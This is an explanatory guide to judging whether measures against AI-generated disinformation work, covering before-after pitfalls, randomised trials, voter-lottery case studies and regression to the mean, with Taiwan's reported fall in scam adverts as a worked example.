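# How to evaluate interventions against AI disinformation when the evidence is mostly before-after stories

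## The three countermeasures and what it means for one to work

AI disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads with artificial intelligence to deceive people. It includes cloned voices, fabricated news photographs, articles that a language model wrote for a fake news site, and deepfakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos that pass for real people and events. A few days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake falsely showed a candidate withdrawing from the race. The UK's Electoral Commission cited that case in April 2026 when it began a pilot to detect political deepfakes ahead of the May elections in England, Scotland and Wales.

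A countermeasure is any step taken to reduce the spread or effect of disinformation. Three common ones are prebunking, which warns people in advance; labels, which put a notice on the content; and provenance, which attaches a record of origin to the file. Governments, platforms and campaigners that adopt one want to know whether it worked, and often want to announce that it did. Their evidence is often a before-after claim, meaning that some figure improved after the measure began. Such claims are weak evidence for reasons that have little to do with AI.

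### Deceptive and harmless AI content

The European Commission's *Online disinformation* page distinguishes disinformation from misinformation by intent. Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive, or for economic or political gain, while misinformation is false content that people share without meaning harm. The same fake video can be disinformation when its maker posts it to deceive people and misinformation when an uncle forwards it to his family in good faith.

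According to *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), a report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a body of fact-checkers and researchers, it is hard and in many cases perhaps impossible to distinguish deliberate deception from inadvertent deception. A broad definition of disinformation may also stifle legitimate speech, while a narrow one may let harmful deception through. European Movement Ireland notes that the European Commission's definition excludes satire, parody and clearly identified partisan commentary.

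Synthetic media is a wider term that covers images, audio, video or text that AI generated or substantially altered, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Much of it does no harm. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds a category that overlaps with both. It defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), content can meet this definition even if nobody intended to mislead. A realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff on a good year is legally a deepfake. An AI-generated sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not, because nobody would think it was real.

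So the chief executive's greeting is a harmless deepfake, and a genuine photograph with a deliberately false caption is disinformation made without AI. Anyone who evaluates a countermeasure has to say whether a figure counts deepfakes or disinformation, because the number of AI-generated files on a platform can rise while the number of deceptive ones falls.

### What each countermeasure does

Prebunking aims to prepare people to resist a falsehood before they encounter it. It grew out of inoculation theory, which the social psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation* (Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) describes two parts, a warning that misleading messages are coming and a refutation in advance, preferably with a weakened example so that people recognise the real falsehood later. Some prebunks address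 a recurring story, such as the claim that scientists disagree about whether human emissions affect the climate. Others teach people to spot a technique used across many topics, such as impersonation or a false choice between two options. The format can be a short video or a game like *Bad News*, in which the player runs a fake news operation. For deepfakes, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, suggests exposing people to AI-generated content so that they can practise detecting it and learn what the tools can do. Harjani and colleagues say a prebunk can still help someone who has seen a falsehood but does not yet believe it.

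A label is a notice that people see or hear at the same time as the content. Some labels flag a story or a source as questionable, and others state only that AI made or altered the item. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required the AI-origin kind for deepfakes that people or organisations publish in a professional capacity. Viewers must be able to perceive the notice without special tools, no later than their first exposure to the deepfake. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers an optional icon in three variants. An AI-origin label does not indicate whether the content is true, so the chief executive's greeting gets one and the photograph with the false caption does not. Such a label reduces deception only if viewers notice it and then believe or share something different because of it.

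Provenance is a record, carried in or with a file, of where its content came from and how it changed. It can describe a camera photograph as well as an AI image. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates two main methods. A watermark hides or displays information in the content itself, in the pixels or the choice of words, while metadata travels alongside the content. The best-known metadata standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under this standard, software bundles statements about authorship, edits or the capture device and signs the bundle cryptographically. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust in the bundle depends on the signer's identity. Software adds the record when someone creates or edits the file, and a platform or journalist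 can later use it to trace the file's origin. Ordinary viewers see metadata or a hidden watermark only if software reads and displays it, which is why the Commission does not let publishers of deepfakes treat an invisible mark as a label. NIST also warns that origin does not guarantee honesty, since anyone can take a legitimate picture out of context.

### An effect is a comparison with something nobody saw

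Suppose a platform wants to protect its users from fake recordings of politicians. In March it plays a fake recording of a minister to 1,000 users, and 40% believe it. In April it shows a prebunking video to all its users. In May it plays a similar fake to another 1,000 users, and 24% believe it. The platform announces that its video cut belief by 16 percentage points.

To say that the video had an effect is to say something about May, and about a May that did not happen. Let Y be the outcome for one user, with the value 1 if the user believes the recording and 0 if not. Write Y(1) for the outcome if the user gets the video and Y(0) for the outcome if the same user, at the same time, does not. The effect of the video on that user is

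Y(1) − Y(0)

For a user who would believe the fake without the video but not with it, the video's effect is 0 − 1 = −1. For a user who would see through the fake either way, the effect is 0 − 0 = 0, even if that user enjoyed the video. *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a World Bank handbook by Gertler and colleagues, defines a programme's impact the same way. For example, the effect of job training on income is a person's income after the training minus the income the same person would have had at that moment without it.

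We can observe only one of the two outcomes. In the textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference*, a patient named Joyce gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have lived only one more year with the new surgery, but her doctors will never find that out. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) called this inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference. When a measure is used, the missing outcome, or counterfactual, is what would have happened to the same people or platform without it. Every evaluation has to find a substitute for the counterfactual, and evaluations differ mainly in how good that substitute is.

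A before-after claim uses the past. It puts March in the place of the May without a video. Campaigners have argued in the same way that lotteries raised voter turnout. The trouble shows up as soon as one splits the change into its parts. With Y(1) and Y(0) now standing for the share of all users who would believe the fake in May, with and without the video:

after − before = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − before]

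The change the platform measured is the effect of the video plus the drift, which is the change that would have happened between March and May anyway. Suppose 30% of users would have believed the May recording without the video. Then 24 − 40 = (24 − 30) + (30 − 40), or −16 = −6 − 10. The video lowered belief by six points, and the other ten points of the drop would have happened without it. The platform cannot work this out from its own two figures because it never observed the 30%.

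### When the past is a fair stand-in

A before-after comparison gives the right answer when the drift is zero, or when the evaluator knows its size. Four conditions have to hold.

The outcome must have had a stable trend. If belief in fake recordings had sat at 40% for a year, March's figure would be a reasonable estimate of May's without the intervention. If belief had been 50% in January and 45% in February, it was already falling by five points a month, and the estimate for May should be 30%. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from two readings, and so needs a run of earlier ones and a reason to think the trend would have continued.

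For a before-after comparison to show that a measure worked, nothing else that affects the outcome can have changed at the same time. This condition fails more often than people expect, because measures tend to be introduced together. On 2 December 2026 the EU's grace period ended for older generative AI systems, which must now mark their output in a machine-readable format. On the same day, a ban took effect on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). If complaints about deepfakes fall in the new year, the timing alone will not show whether the marking or the ban caused the drop.

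A before-after comparison requires the measurement to have stayed the same. The platform's May recording might have been a less convincing fake than the March one, or the most credulous users might have left in between. Counts of content are even less reliable. A platform that updates its detection software will find more deepfakes even if the number hasn't increased, and a team that switches from the legal definition of a deepfake to one that requires intent will immediately report fewer.

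Finally, the start date must not have been chosen because things were unusually bad. Organisations usually act after a scandal, so the "before" figure is often the worst in the series, and a more ordinary month would have followed anyway. Interpreting Taiwan's 94% fall in scam adverts therefore requires knowing whether the starting month was unusually bad.

Drift can also make an effective measure look like a failure. Deepfakes of candidates may multiply as an election approaches, and a before-after chart would then show an increase even if the measure held it to half of what it would have been.

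Sometimes the conditions hold fairly obviously. If a platform blocks one exact file and uploads of that file stop within the minute, a before-after comparison is enough, because the change is large and immediate and no other cause fits the timing. What people believe and share is different because it changes slowly and is affected by the news.

### Randomisation, and how to read its results

Randomisation gives a better substitute for the missing May. In April the platform could have picked 2,000 users, tossed a coin for each one, and shown the video only to those whose coin came up heads. The users without the video are the control group, and their average in May stands in for Y(0). Because chance alone decides who is in which group, the groups tend to be similar in age, politics, suspicion of politicians and everything else, including traits nobody recorded. Both groups also live through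 the same spring and hear the same recording, so trends, news events and changes in the test affect both alike. The experiment does not reveal the effect on any single user, but it can estimate the average effect, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

Randomisation can still go wrong in the field. The *Handbook on Impact Evaluation* includes among the practical issues spillovers, as when users share the video with friends in the control group, and selective attrition, when certain kinds of people drop out of one group more than the other.

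Suppose each group has 1,000 users, and in May 300 people in the control group believe the recording, compared with 240 in the group that saw the video. Belief is then 30% in the control group and 24% in the video group, a difference of 6 percentage points. It is also 20 percent lower in the video group, because 6 is a fifth of 30. Both figures are correct, but press releases tend to use the larger one. If belief were 3% in the control group and 2.4% in the video group, it would also be 20 percent lower, but the difference would be only 0.6 percentage points, or six people in a thousand.

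Another toss of the coins would have put different people in each group and given a slightly different answer. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range around the estimate. If researchers ran the experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. For two proportions, a standard approximation is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error here is

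√(0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) ≈ 0.02

This gives 6 points plus or minus 3.9, so the data are consistent with a fall in belief of about 2 to 10 points. With only 100 users in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 6, so the platform could not rule out that the video had no effect or increased belief.

The interval accounts only for chance differences between the groups of users. If the platform calculated one for its original before-after figure, from the 1,000 users in March and the 1,000 in May, it would get a fall of 12 to 20 points, which excludes the true effect of 6 points. Testing a million users in each month would narrow the range but leave it centred on the same wrong estimate.

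## What lotteries and payments for voters show about before-after claims

Voter turnout is easier to measure than belief in a fake recording. Election officials count ballots, publish totals and record who voted, in much the same way each time. Campaigners in Los Angeles and Philadelphia have offered cash prizes for voting and then announced that the prizes raised turnout. Researchers have tested similar offers with control groups, so readers can judge the announcements.

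### A $25,000 prize in Los Angeles

In the Los Angeles primary on 3 March 2015, only about 12% of registered voters took part in school board district 5, a heavily Latino area. Antonio Gonzalez, president of a nonprofit called the Southwest Voter Registration Education Project, decided to hold a lottery, Votería, that would give $25,000 to one person who voted in the district's runoff on 19 May. He had three weeks, and he spent $50,000 on a lawyer, a website and publicity in English and Spanish, according to *Vote…And Win The Lottery*, an article on the nonprofit news site The Philadelphia Citizen.

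The Citizen judged that the prize seemed to have worked, because turnout in the district was nearly 10%, above the forecast of 6 to 8%. A forecast is one of several ways to estimate what turnout in the May election would have been without the prize, and they give different answers.

Comparing them requires turnout rates. The day after the vote, the Associated Press (2015) put unofficial turnout in district 5 at 8.5%, on about 23,000 ballots, with more still to count. These figures imply about 270,000 registered voters. Ballotpedia's *Los Angeles Unified School District elections (2015)* gives a certified total of 26,622 votes, so final turnout was about 9.8%. The same seat had gone to a runoff in May 2011, which ended 10,741 votes to 10,139, according to *Former teacher Bennett Kayser declared winner of L.A. Unified seat*, a report by the local public radio station KPCC. LAist, a Los Angeles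 news site, put the number of registered voters at 238,000, which makes turnout in 2011 about 8.8%.

The rows for the other two school board districts that voted on 19 May use the unofficial 8.5% because their figures come from the same early count.

| Substitute for May 2015 without the prize | Turnout there | Turnout in district 5 | Apparent effect of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 5 primary, March 2015 | about 12% | 9.8% | −2 points |
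| Forecast in The Philadelphia Citizen | 6 to 8% | 9.8% | +2 to +4 points |
| District 5 runoff, May 2011 | 8.8% | 9.8% | +1 point |
| One other district, same day | 9.2% | 8.5% | −0.7 points |
| The other district, same day | 5.9% | 8.5% | +2.6 points |

The primary is the most obvious "before", but it is a poor baseline because more people vote in a Los Angeles primary than in the runoff that follows. Using it makes the prize look harmful. In March 2011 about 33,000 people voted in the district 5 race, about 24,700 of them counted by Los Angeles and the rest by neighbouring cities, according to the Los Angeles City Clerk's *Certified Results March 8, 2011 Primary Nominating and Consolidated Elections* (2011). About 20,900 voted in that year's runoff, which had no prize. The March 2011 ballot also included seven city council seats and ten city measures. In May 2015 Los Angeles voters had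 only three school board seats and one council seat to fill, as KPCC (2015) reported before the vote. Some fall between March and May was therefore likely even without a prize, but we can only guess how large it would have been.

The forecast is a guess too, and the Citizen gave no source for it. Fernando Guerra, who runs a research centre on Los Angeles at Loyola Marymount University, told the Associated Press that he had expected about 7.5%, and KPCC expected less than 10% across all the races. If the Citizen's and Guerra's forecasts were two points too low, as they easily could be when so few people vote, most or all of the effect disappears.

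The 2011 runoff is a better match, since it was for the same seat in the same month. The Citizen described turnout in 2015 as a 25 percent leap over 2011. That is close to the 27% rise in the number of votes, from 20,880 to 26,622. But the number of registered voters also grew by about 14%, so the share of them who voted rose by only about one point. In a special runoff for the seat in May 2019, 9.22% of registered voters took part, according to Los Angeles County's *Election Statistics* (2019). Runoffs for this seat seem to draw about 9% of registered voters, and a difference of one point from that is small.

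The Citizen mentioned only one neighbouring district, where 5% voted. The prize looks like a success compared with that district, but like a waste of money compared with the other, where 9.2% voted. A better test would be whether turnout rose more in district 5 than in the other two districts since 2011 (a method called difference-in-differences). But those two had no runoff in May 2011 to compare with, because their candidates had won outright majorities in the March primary.

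The districts also differed in ways that had nothing to do with the prize. Gonzalez said he had chosen a race with little publicity so that he could test the idea without interference, but Ballotpedia's account does not fit this. By 13 May the candidates in district 5 had spent about $494,000, compared with $320,000 in district 7 and $174,000 in district 3. Political committees tied to the charter schools association and the teachers' union had also put out negative flyers and television ads in district 5. The advertising is a confounder, something other than the prize that affects the outcome and differs between the groups compared. It may have reminded people to vote or put them off voting, so we cannot tell in which direction it distorts the comparison. KPCC put the cost of the 2011 primary and runoff at about $3 million, so that race was no quieter.

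### The exit poll and the missing trial

Guerra's team interviewed 560 people in district 5 after they had voted. Of these, 16% had heard of the prize, and 20% of those who had heard of it said it was why they voted. Both percentages sound respectable, but the second is a share of the first:

560 × 0.16 ≈ 90 people had heard of the prize
90 × 0.20 = 18 people credited it
18 / 560 ≈ 3.2% of voters

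With a sample of 560, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8% to 4.7%. If the prize produced 3.2% of the 26,622 votes, it added about 850 votes, or 0.3 percentage points of turnout. The prize and the $50,000 total about $75,000, or nearly $90 for each of those votes.

Even this small figure depends on what people said about their motives. Some of the 18 may have been regular voters who liked the prize. Ivan Rojas, the security guard who won the $25,000, said that he votes regularly, would have voted anyway and barely remembered the contest, according to KPCC's *$25,000 goes to LAUSD board election lottery winner*.

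The claimed effect grew as people repeated it. In July, Gonzalez told Reuters that 25 percent of people had voted because of the prize (Tso 2015, *California man wins $25K in contest to encourage voter turnout*). He had probably mistaken a share of those who knew about the prize for a share of everyone. The Citizen later added an editor's note to its article, reporting that turnout rose from 46 percent to 80 percent among people who had heard of Votería. The note gives no method, and the 80 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the others. If 16 percent of voters had heard of the prize, that is about 4,300 people. If they were 80 percent of everyone who had heard of it, only about 5,300 people in the district knew about it, despite a publicity campaign in two languages and a mailing about the prize to 7,000 registered voters.

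The mailing was part of a randomised trial, the best evidence anyone set out to collect. Guerra sent flyers to 21,000 registered voters in three groups of 7,000. One group got information about the prize, another got information about the election alone, and the third got a flyer about the state's water crisis. He planned to look up all of them in the county's voting records. The design is good because the election flyer separates the effect of the prize from the effect of a reminder, and the water flyer separates it from the effect of getting any mail. Using voting records also means the researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory or motives.

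The flyer trial appears to have no published result. StudyLA's *LA Votes*, the university centre's overview of its election work, covers exit polls and surveys but not the flyers. Unpublished trials are a general problem, because published ones tend to have more striking results.

Even a published result from Guerra's trial might have settled little about whether the Votería flyer raised turnout. With 7,000 people in each group and turnout near 10%, the confidence interval around a difference between two groups is about one percentage point either way. In *Turning Out Unlikely Voters?*, Hill and Kousser (2015) tested nearly 150,000 letters in California's 2014 primary, sent to people who voted in general elections but not in primaries. One letter raised turnout by 0.5 points, from 9.3%. If the flyer had the same effect, Guerra's trial would probably not have detected it.

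### Art signs and a lottery in Philadelphia

For Philadelphia's mayoral election on 3 November 2015, a project called Next Stop Democracy commissioned 60 artists to make new "Vote here" signs, which it placed in groups of three near 20 polling places. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania compared these polling places with 20 control sites that had no new signs. Turnout at the polling places with signs was about 44% higher than in 2011, but it had risen by a similar percentage at the control sites, according to *Did Next Stop Democracy's public art inspire more voters?*, a commentary from WHYY, the city's public radio station.

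Without the control sites, the organisers could have accurately reported a 44% rise. But whatever brought more people out between the two elections did so at polling places with and without signs. Twenty sites in each group are too few to rule out a small effect of the signs. Voters also said they felt more welcome, and three out of four who saw the signs liked them.

In the same election, The Philadelphia Citizen ran its own lottery, giving $10,000 to a voter at a randomly chosen polling place and time. Pollsters found that 30% of voters had known about the lottery and that turnout was 5% higher in that group. The Philadelphia Citizen's *The Citizen Voting Lottery on the BBC* concluded that "the ploy worked" and that the city would have had 50,000 more votes if everyone had known. Its *The Winner Is …* (2017) made the same claim when the site gave another $5,000 to a woman who said she always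 votes.

The estimate of 50,000 extra votes does not follow even if the lottery caused the difference. It requires turnout to rise by five percentage points across an electorate of about a million. But 30% already knew about the lottery, so the count already included their extra votes, and telling the other 700,000 would add 35,000. If "five percent" meant five percent of a 25% turnout, the rise is only 1.25 points, and telling them would add about 9,000.

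### Selection into awareness

Comparing people who knew about the lottery with people who did not avoids the problem of drift, because both groups lived through the same campaign. But nobody assigned people to know about the lottery. They found out by reading a civic news site, listening to local radio, talking to neighbours who follow politics or standing in a queue at a polling place, and people who do those things vote more often than others. This is selection into awareness, in which people end up in the informed group for reasons that also affect whether they vote.

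Suppose a city has 1,000 registered voters. Of the 400 who follow local politics, 40% vote, and of the 600 who don't, 15% vote. That makes 160 + 90 = 250 votes, or 25% turnout, about the same as Philadelphia's. Now suppose someone announces a lottery that has no effect on whether anyone votes. The news reaches 160 of the 400 who follow politics and 140 of the 600 who don't, or 30% of registered voters.

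Turnout among those who have heard = (160 × 0.40 + 140 × 0.15) / 300 = 85 / 300 ≈ 28%

Turnout among those who have not = (240 × 0.40 + 460 × 0.15) / 700 = 165 / 700 ≈ 24%

The gap is nearly five points, though the lottery moved no one. Pollsters in this city would find what the Philadelphia pollsters found.

Campaigns widen the gap because they send canvassers and leaflets mainly to likely voters, and the contact itself raises turnout. As Guerra told LAist, "if you contact people, they're going to turn out". Someone a campaign has visited is more likely to have heard about a prize, for instance from the canvasser, and more likely to vote, whether or not the prize matters to them.

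An evaluator can try to correct for this by comparing informed and uninformed people who are alike in age, voting history and interest in politics, but this helps only to the extent that someone has measured the traits that matter. A platform has the same problem when it compares users who remember its prebunking video with users who don't, because those who remember it may already have been more careful.

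### A randomised lottery on a campus

La Raja and Schaffner (2022), in *A cash lottery increases voter turnout*, avoided the problem by choosing at random which students would hear about a lottery for voters. US federal law forbids rewarding people for voting in federal elections, and most states do not allow it either, so they used the February 2019 student government election at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, held online over three days. They divided 22,680 undergraduates into three groups. A politics professor emailed 3,779 of them, urging them to vote and entering them in a draw for five $300 prizes if they did. Another 3,778 got the same email without the draw, and the remaining 15,123 got no email. The university's technology office then counted the voters in each group.

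Turnout was 15.9% among students who got no email, 18.0% among those who got the plain reminder email and 21.9% among those whose email offered a prize. The lottery's effect is the difference between the two emails, 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 5.7). Comparing the lottery email with no email gives 6 points, but about a third of that came from the reminder. In Los Angeles and Philadelphia, nobody could separate the effect of the prize from the effect of a reminder, because publicity for the prize also publicized the election.

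Over the same period turnout on the whole campus fell, from 17.8% in 2018 to 15% in 2019. Anyone who had only those two figures would conclude that the lottery had put students off. The group figures show what happened instead. The lottery email brought in about 227 extra votes and the plain email about 78, which together come to 1.2 points of turnout across the university's 24,829 undergraduates. In the terms used earlier for the platform's video,

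after − before = effect + drift
−2.8 = 1.2 + (−4.0)

Turnout would have dropped by about four points without the emails. Most students never got the lottery offer, so even a strong effect on those who did was too small to show in the campus total. The "before" figure was also uncertain, since the email told students that 16% had voted the previous year, while the paper reports 17.8%.

The experiment's data can also be used to estimate selection into awareness, because the researchers could see who opened the emails. In the group whose email had no prize, 20.3% of students who opened it voted, compared with about 12% (by subtraction) of those who did not, a gap of more than eight points. The email raised turnout by 2.1 points across the group, which explains about three points of the gap if all of the increase came from the 72% who opened it. The other five or so points must come from differences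 between students who open an email about student elections and students who don't. This is as large as the whole difference that The Philadelphia Citizen credited to its lottery.

The best estimate includes everyone in each group, whether or not they opened the email. La Raja and Schaffner also report a lottery effect of 6.5 points among students who opened an email, but that comparison is less reliable. The subject lines differed, and one of them mentioned $300, so students who opened the lottery email may have differed from those who opened the other.

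The same offer may do less in a contest where most of the willing already vote, because these elections are online, attract little attention, and draw only about one student in six. Spillovers are also possible, since students could tell their friends about the draw. La Raja and Schaffner calculate that extending the lottery to every student would cost $1.58 per extra vote, but this assumes that the same five prizes would be as attractive to the whole campus. The winners would be drawn from more than 5,000 voters, compared with about 830 in the experiment, so each voter's chance of winning would be about a sixth as good.

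La Raja and Schaffner say that, judging by commentary, lotteries in two US cities seemed to raise voter turnout, but that they knew of no study that had evaluated the lotteries.

### Payments, registration and fines

In other controlled studies, too, payments led some people to vote. Panagopoulos sent residents of two Californian towns a letter promising them a randomly assigned $2, $10 or $25 for voting. La Raja and Schaffner call the results mixed and report that each extra $10 raised the probability of voting by 1.5 percentage points. This is an expensive way to get votes, because the money also goes to people who would have voted anyway. If 200 of 1,000 residents would vote without payment, offering everyone an extra $10 brings in 15 more voters and costs $2,150, or about $143 per added vote.

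John, MacDonald and Sanders ran a randomised trial of a lottery for people who registered to vote in a London borough. La Raja and Schaffner report that the lottery raised registration by just under 2 percentage points, from a baseline of about 46%, but some people who register for a prize will not go on to vote.

The evidence from Peru covers the whole country and involves a fine instead of a prize. Voting there is compulsory, and until 2006 anyone who failed to vote owed about 27% of the monthly minimum wage. A law passed that year cut the fine to a half, a quarter or an eighth of that amount, depending on how poor the voter's district was. National turnout has declined since then, though it stayed above 80% through 2016. Someone relying on a before-after comparison would attribute the whole decline to the smaller fines.

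León Ciliotta, Martinez and Gonzales (2019), in *How Effective Are Monetary Incentives to Vote?*, compared districts where the fine for not voting fell by different amounts. A national change in voters' mood would affect all of these districts, not only those where the fine fell most. They estimate that a fine 10 soles lower, about $3, reduces turnout by 0.5 percentage points. Feierherd, Tuñón and Julcarima-Alvarez (2021), in *Does the Monetary Cost of Abstaining Increase Turnout?*, compared districts with almost the same share of poor residents that fell on opposite sides of the line that sets the fine, so that the fine in one was twice that in the other. The higher fine raised turnout by roughly one percent, from an average of 81.6%. For the same doubling, the estimate of León Ciliotta and colleagues implies an increase of between one and just over two points. The two results are close,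 and because the designs have different weaknesses, together they give better support than either gives alone.

The average effect across the country was less than a third of the effect in León's earlier experiment, in which people went door to door telling voters what the new fine was. Researchers call this a voltage drop, and it is common when a government or company takes up something that worked in a small trial. Sometimes the cause is worse delivery, with less careful staff or less money per person. In *The effectiveness of monetary incentives to vote*, Gonzales, León and Martinez think the main cause in Peru was that voters didn't know the fine had changed. Unlike the experiment, the law did not inform voters of the new fine, and many still had the old amount in mind four years later.

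Google searches about the fine increased after the reform, especially in the later years, and a given change in the fine had more than three times as large an effect in the 2016 election as in 2011. Both are what one would expect if people were slowly finding out about the change. Better collection could account for some of the growth in the effect, since the share of fines paid or excused rose from 22% to 49% between those elections. But León Ciliotta and colleagues found that their results held when they allowed for this. Similarly, a prebunking video could have a weaker effect in a feed, where most people scroll past it, than in a trial where people sit and watch it.

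Most of the extra votes that the fines produced were blank or invalid. In the first round of the presidential elections, a fine 10 soles higher raised blank or invalid votes by 0.37% of registered voters, which was 86% of the increase in turnout. The fines did raise turnout, but they did little to get more citizens to choose their government. A small part of the rise came from the way turnout is calculated. Young people getting their first identity card could give an address in a low-fine district, which reduced the number of registered voters in high-fine districts and so raised the turnout rate there. León Ciliotta and colleagues estimate that this accounts for no more than a fifth of the effect.

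Incentives can raise turnout, by between half a point and about four points in these studies, depending on the sum, the election and how many people know about the incentive. In Los Angeles, the turnout figures that could stand in for an election without a prize ranged from 5.9% to 12%, a spread of six points. Votería and the Philadelphia lottery may well have brought in some voters, but an effect of that size would be hidden by the differences between elections or districts. No further analysis of the same figures could have detected it without a control group, like the 14,000 people in Los Angeles who got a flyer about something else.

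## Regression to the mean, and Taiwan's 94% fall in scam adverts

Campaigners who want to raise turnout tend to pick a place where it has been low, as Votería's organiser did, and platforms tend to act after a scandal. In both cases, the figures usually return to more ordinary levels whether or not anyone does anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

### How far an unusual figure moves back by itself

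If a figure has a stable average and spread, the usual prediction of its next value is

expected next value = mean + r × (this value − mean)

Here r is the correlation between successive values. If r is 1, an unusual value is followed by an equally unusual one, and if r is 0, the best guess for the next value is the mean, whatever the current value is.

Take an invented city where turnout in the districts averages 15%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 4 points, and where r is 0.5. Turnout in one district falls to 7%, and a campaign chooses the district for that reason. The expected turnout at the next election is

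15 + 0.5 × (7 − 15) = 11

Turnout should rise by four points without any intervention. The campus lottery at Amherst raised it by 3.9 points over a plain reminder, so regression to the mean alone could be mistaken for one of the strongest effects in the turnout studies.

This happens because turnout depends partly on lasting factors, such as how old the residents are, and partly on temporary ones, such as rain or a dull race. A district's turnout usually falls as low as 7% only when both kinds of factor lower it. The lasting factors will still lower turnout at the next election, but the temporary ones probably won't all recur. If the temporary part is pure chance, r is the share of the variance that comes from the lasting factors.

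The next result will vary around 11% with a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 3.5 points. If that variation follows a bell curve, turnout will rise in about seven of every eight districts that had fallen to 7%, even if a consultant hired to raise it does nothing.

After a spike, regression to the mean makes a fall likely. Suppose a platform gets 1,000 deepfake complaints in an average month, the correlation (r) between one month's complaints and the next's is 0.4, and the platform introduces labels after a month with 1,600. Even if the labels do nothing, we would expect 1,000 + 0.4 × 600 = 1,240 complaints the next month, a fall of more than a fifth. A chart of the previous year would show that 1,240 is still above average.

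When an intervention follows a spike, an evaluator can reduce the bias by using the whole previous year as the baseline, or by measuring again after the decision to act and before the intervention begins. A comparison series also helps if it had a similar spike. Complaints on a platform that had an ordinary month would not be expected to fall, so comparing against them would make the labels look more effective than they were.

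Regression to the mean is a limited explanation because, on average, it moves a figure towards its mean but never past it. The mean can also change. If cheap AI tools have permanently raised the number of deepfakes, the bad month may be the new normal, and a fall from it would need another explanation.

### Where the 94% comes from

The claim about Taiwan concerns fraud rather than election disinformation, but it has the same form as claims about election deepfakes, and many of the adverts were AI disinformation, since people made them with AI to deceive. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until May 2024, describes a surge of adverts in which trusted figures such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, seemed to sell cryptocurrency or give free investment advice. Taiwan passed two laws in 2024. The Digital Signature Act came in May, and the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act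 took effect on 31 July, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA). The second law requires large platforms to verify who is paying for an advert and to remove fraudulent ones quickly.

In one talk Tang said that impersonation scam adverts dropped by more than 94% within 12 months of the law taking effect. Elsewhere the same percentage applies to "deepfake impersonation scams", to "deepfake scams" and to "deepfake investment scams" in 2025, a problem that Tang called "all but solved". These categories differ, since an advert with a stolen photograph of a famous investor is an impersonation advert but not a deepfake. The number of adverts also differs from the number of scams, because one advert may deceive a hundred people or nobody.

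Tang cites "official sources" without naming them. The nearest official figure comes from the ministry, which told reporters in June 2025 that fake celebrity adverts had fallen from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 a week (Taipei Times, 2025). The ministry counted adverts that its own AI scanner found online. The count did not include victims or all scam adverts, and it was not limited to adverts made with AI.

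Even the starting figure varies between sources. A favourable account from DKI APCSS (2026), a US defence studies centre in Hawaii, reports that the weekly number fell from 77,000 to below 900. GovInsider's *Taiwan's digital ministry uses AI to combat online fraud and deep fakes* reports that the ministry's system inspected an average of 30,000 items a day in May 2024 and reported 5,000 to 10,000 as suspicious. If the suspicious items were also counted daily, there were 35,000 to 70,000 a week.

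A fall from 30,000 scam adverts to 1,000 is 97%, and a fall from 77,000 to 900 is nearly 99%. A 94% fall that ended at 1,000 would have started at about 17,000. The choice of baseline barely changes the headline percentage, but the share of adverts remaining ranges from 6% to about 1%. A published weekly series would settle which figure is right.

The scanner's count could also have fallen because it missed more adverts. A ministry official said that fraudsters kept changing their tactics and that the ministry would keep training the scanner with new keywords, so it may miss adverts with unfamiliar wording. The ministry did not simply scan fewer items, though, as GovInsider reports that capacity later grew to 40,000 a day.

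### Was May 2024 an unusually bad month?

Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau asks platforms to take down fraudulent investment adverts, and it made about 50,000 such requests between June and the end of December 2023 (Taipei Times, 2024). A police notice, 165全民防騙網's *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告 國內知名人士重複遭冒用* (2024), gives a total of more than 130,000 from 28 June 2023 to 30 June 2024. Of these, 46,517 went to Meta and 1,466 to Google in the second quarter of 2024. Requests therefore averaged roughly 8,000 a month in the second half of 2023, 11,000 in the first quarter of 2024 and 16,000 in the second.

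The ministry's baseline comes from a quarter when police requests were at about twice the previous year's rate. Overall fraud was also high. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, found in *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討* that telecom and online fraud cases had passed 20,000 in 2023, a record. Legislators acted because fraud was bad, which is when regression to the mean is most likely to make a law look more effective than it is.

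Regression to the mean cannot explain most of this fall. Suppose the scanner's count in late 2023 was half its May 2024 level, as the police count was. Returning to that level would have taken it from 30,000 to 15,000 a week. The count ended below 1,000, far below any plausible average. The police count had also been climbing steadily, which looks more like a rising trend than a single freak month. Such a trend would make the later fall more impressive.

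### Other counts of the same adverts

Some counts fell less. The Taipei Times report that gave the ministry's figure also said police had taken down more than 63,000 adverts from January to May 2025. That is about 12,600 a month, 21% fewer than in the second quarter of 2024 but still more than in late 2023. According to another police figure, quoted by DKI APCSS, Meta removed 26,000 scam adverts between March and June 2025, 44% fewer than police had reported to Meta in the same season a year earlier.

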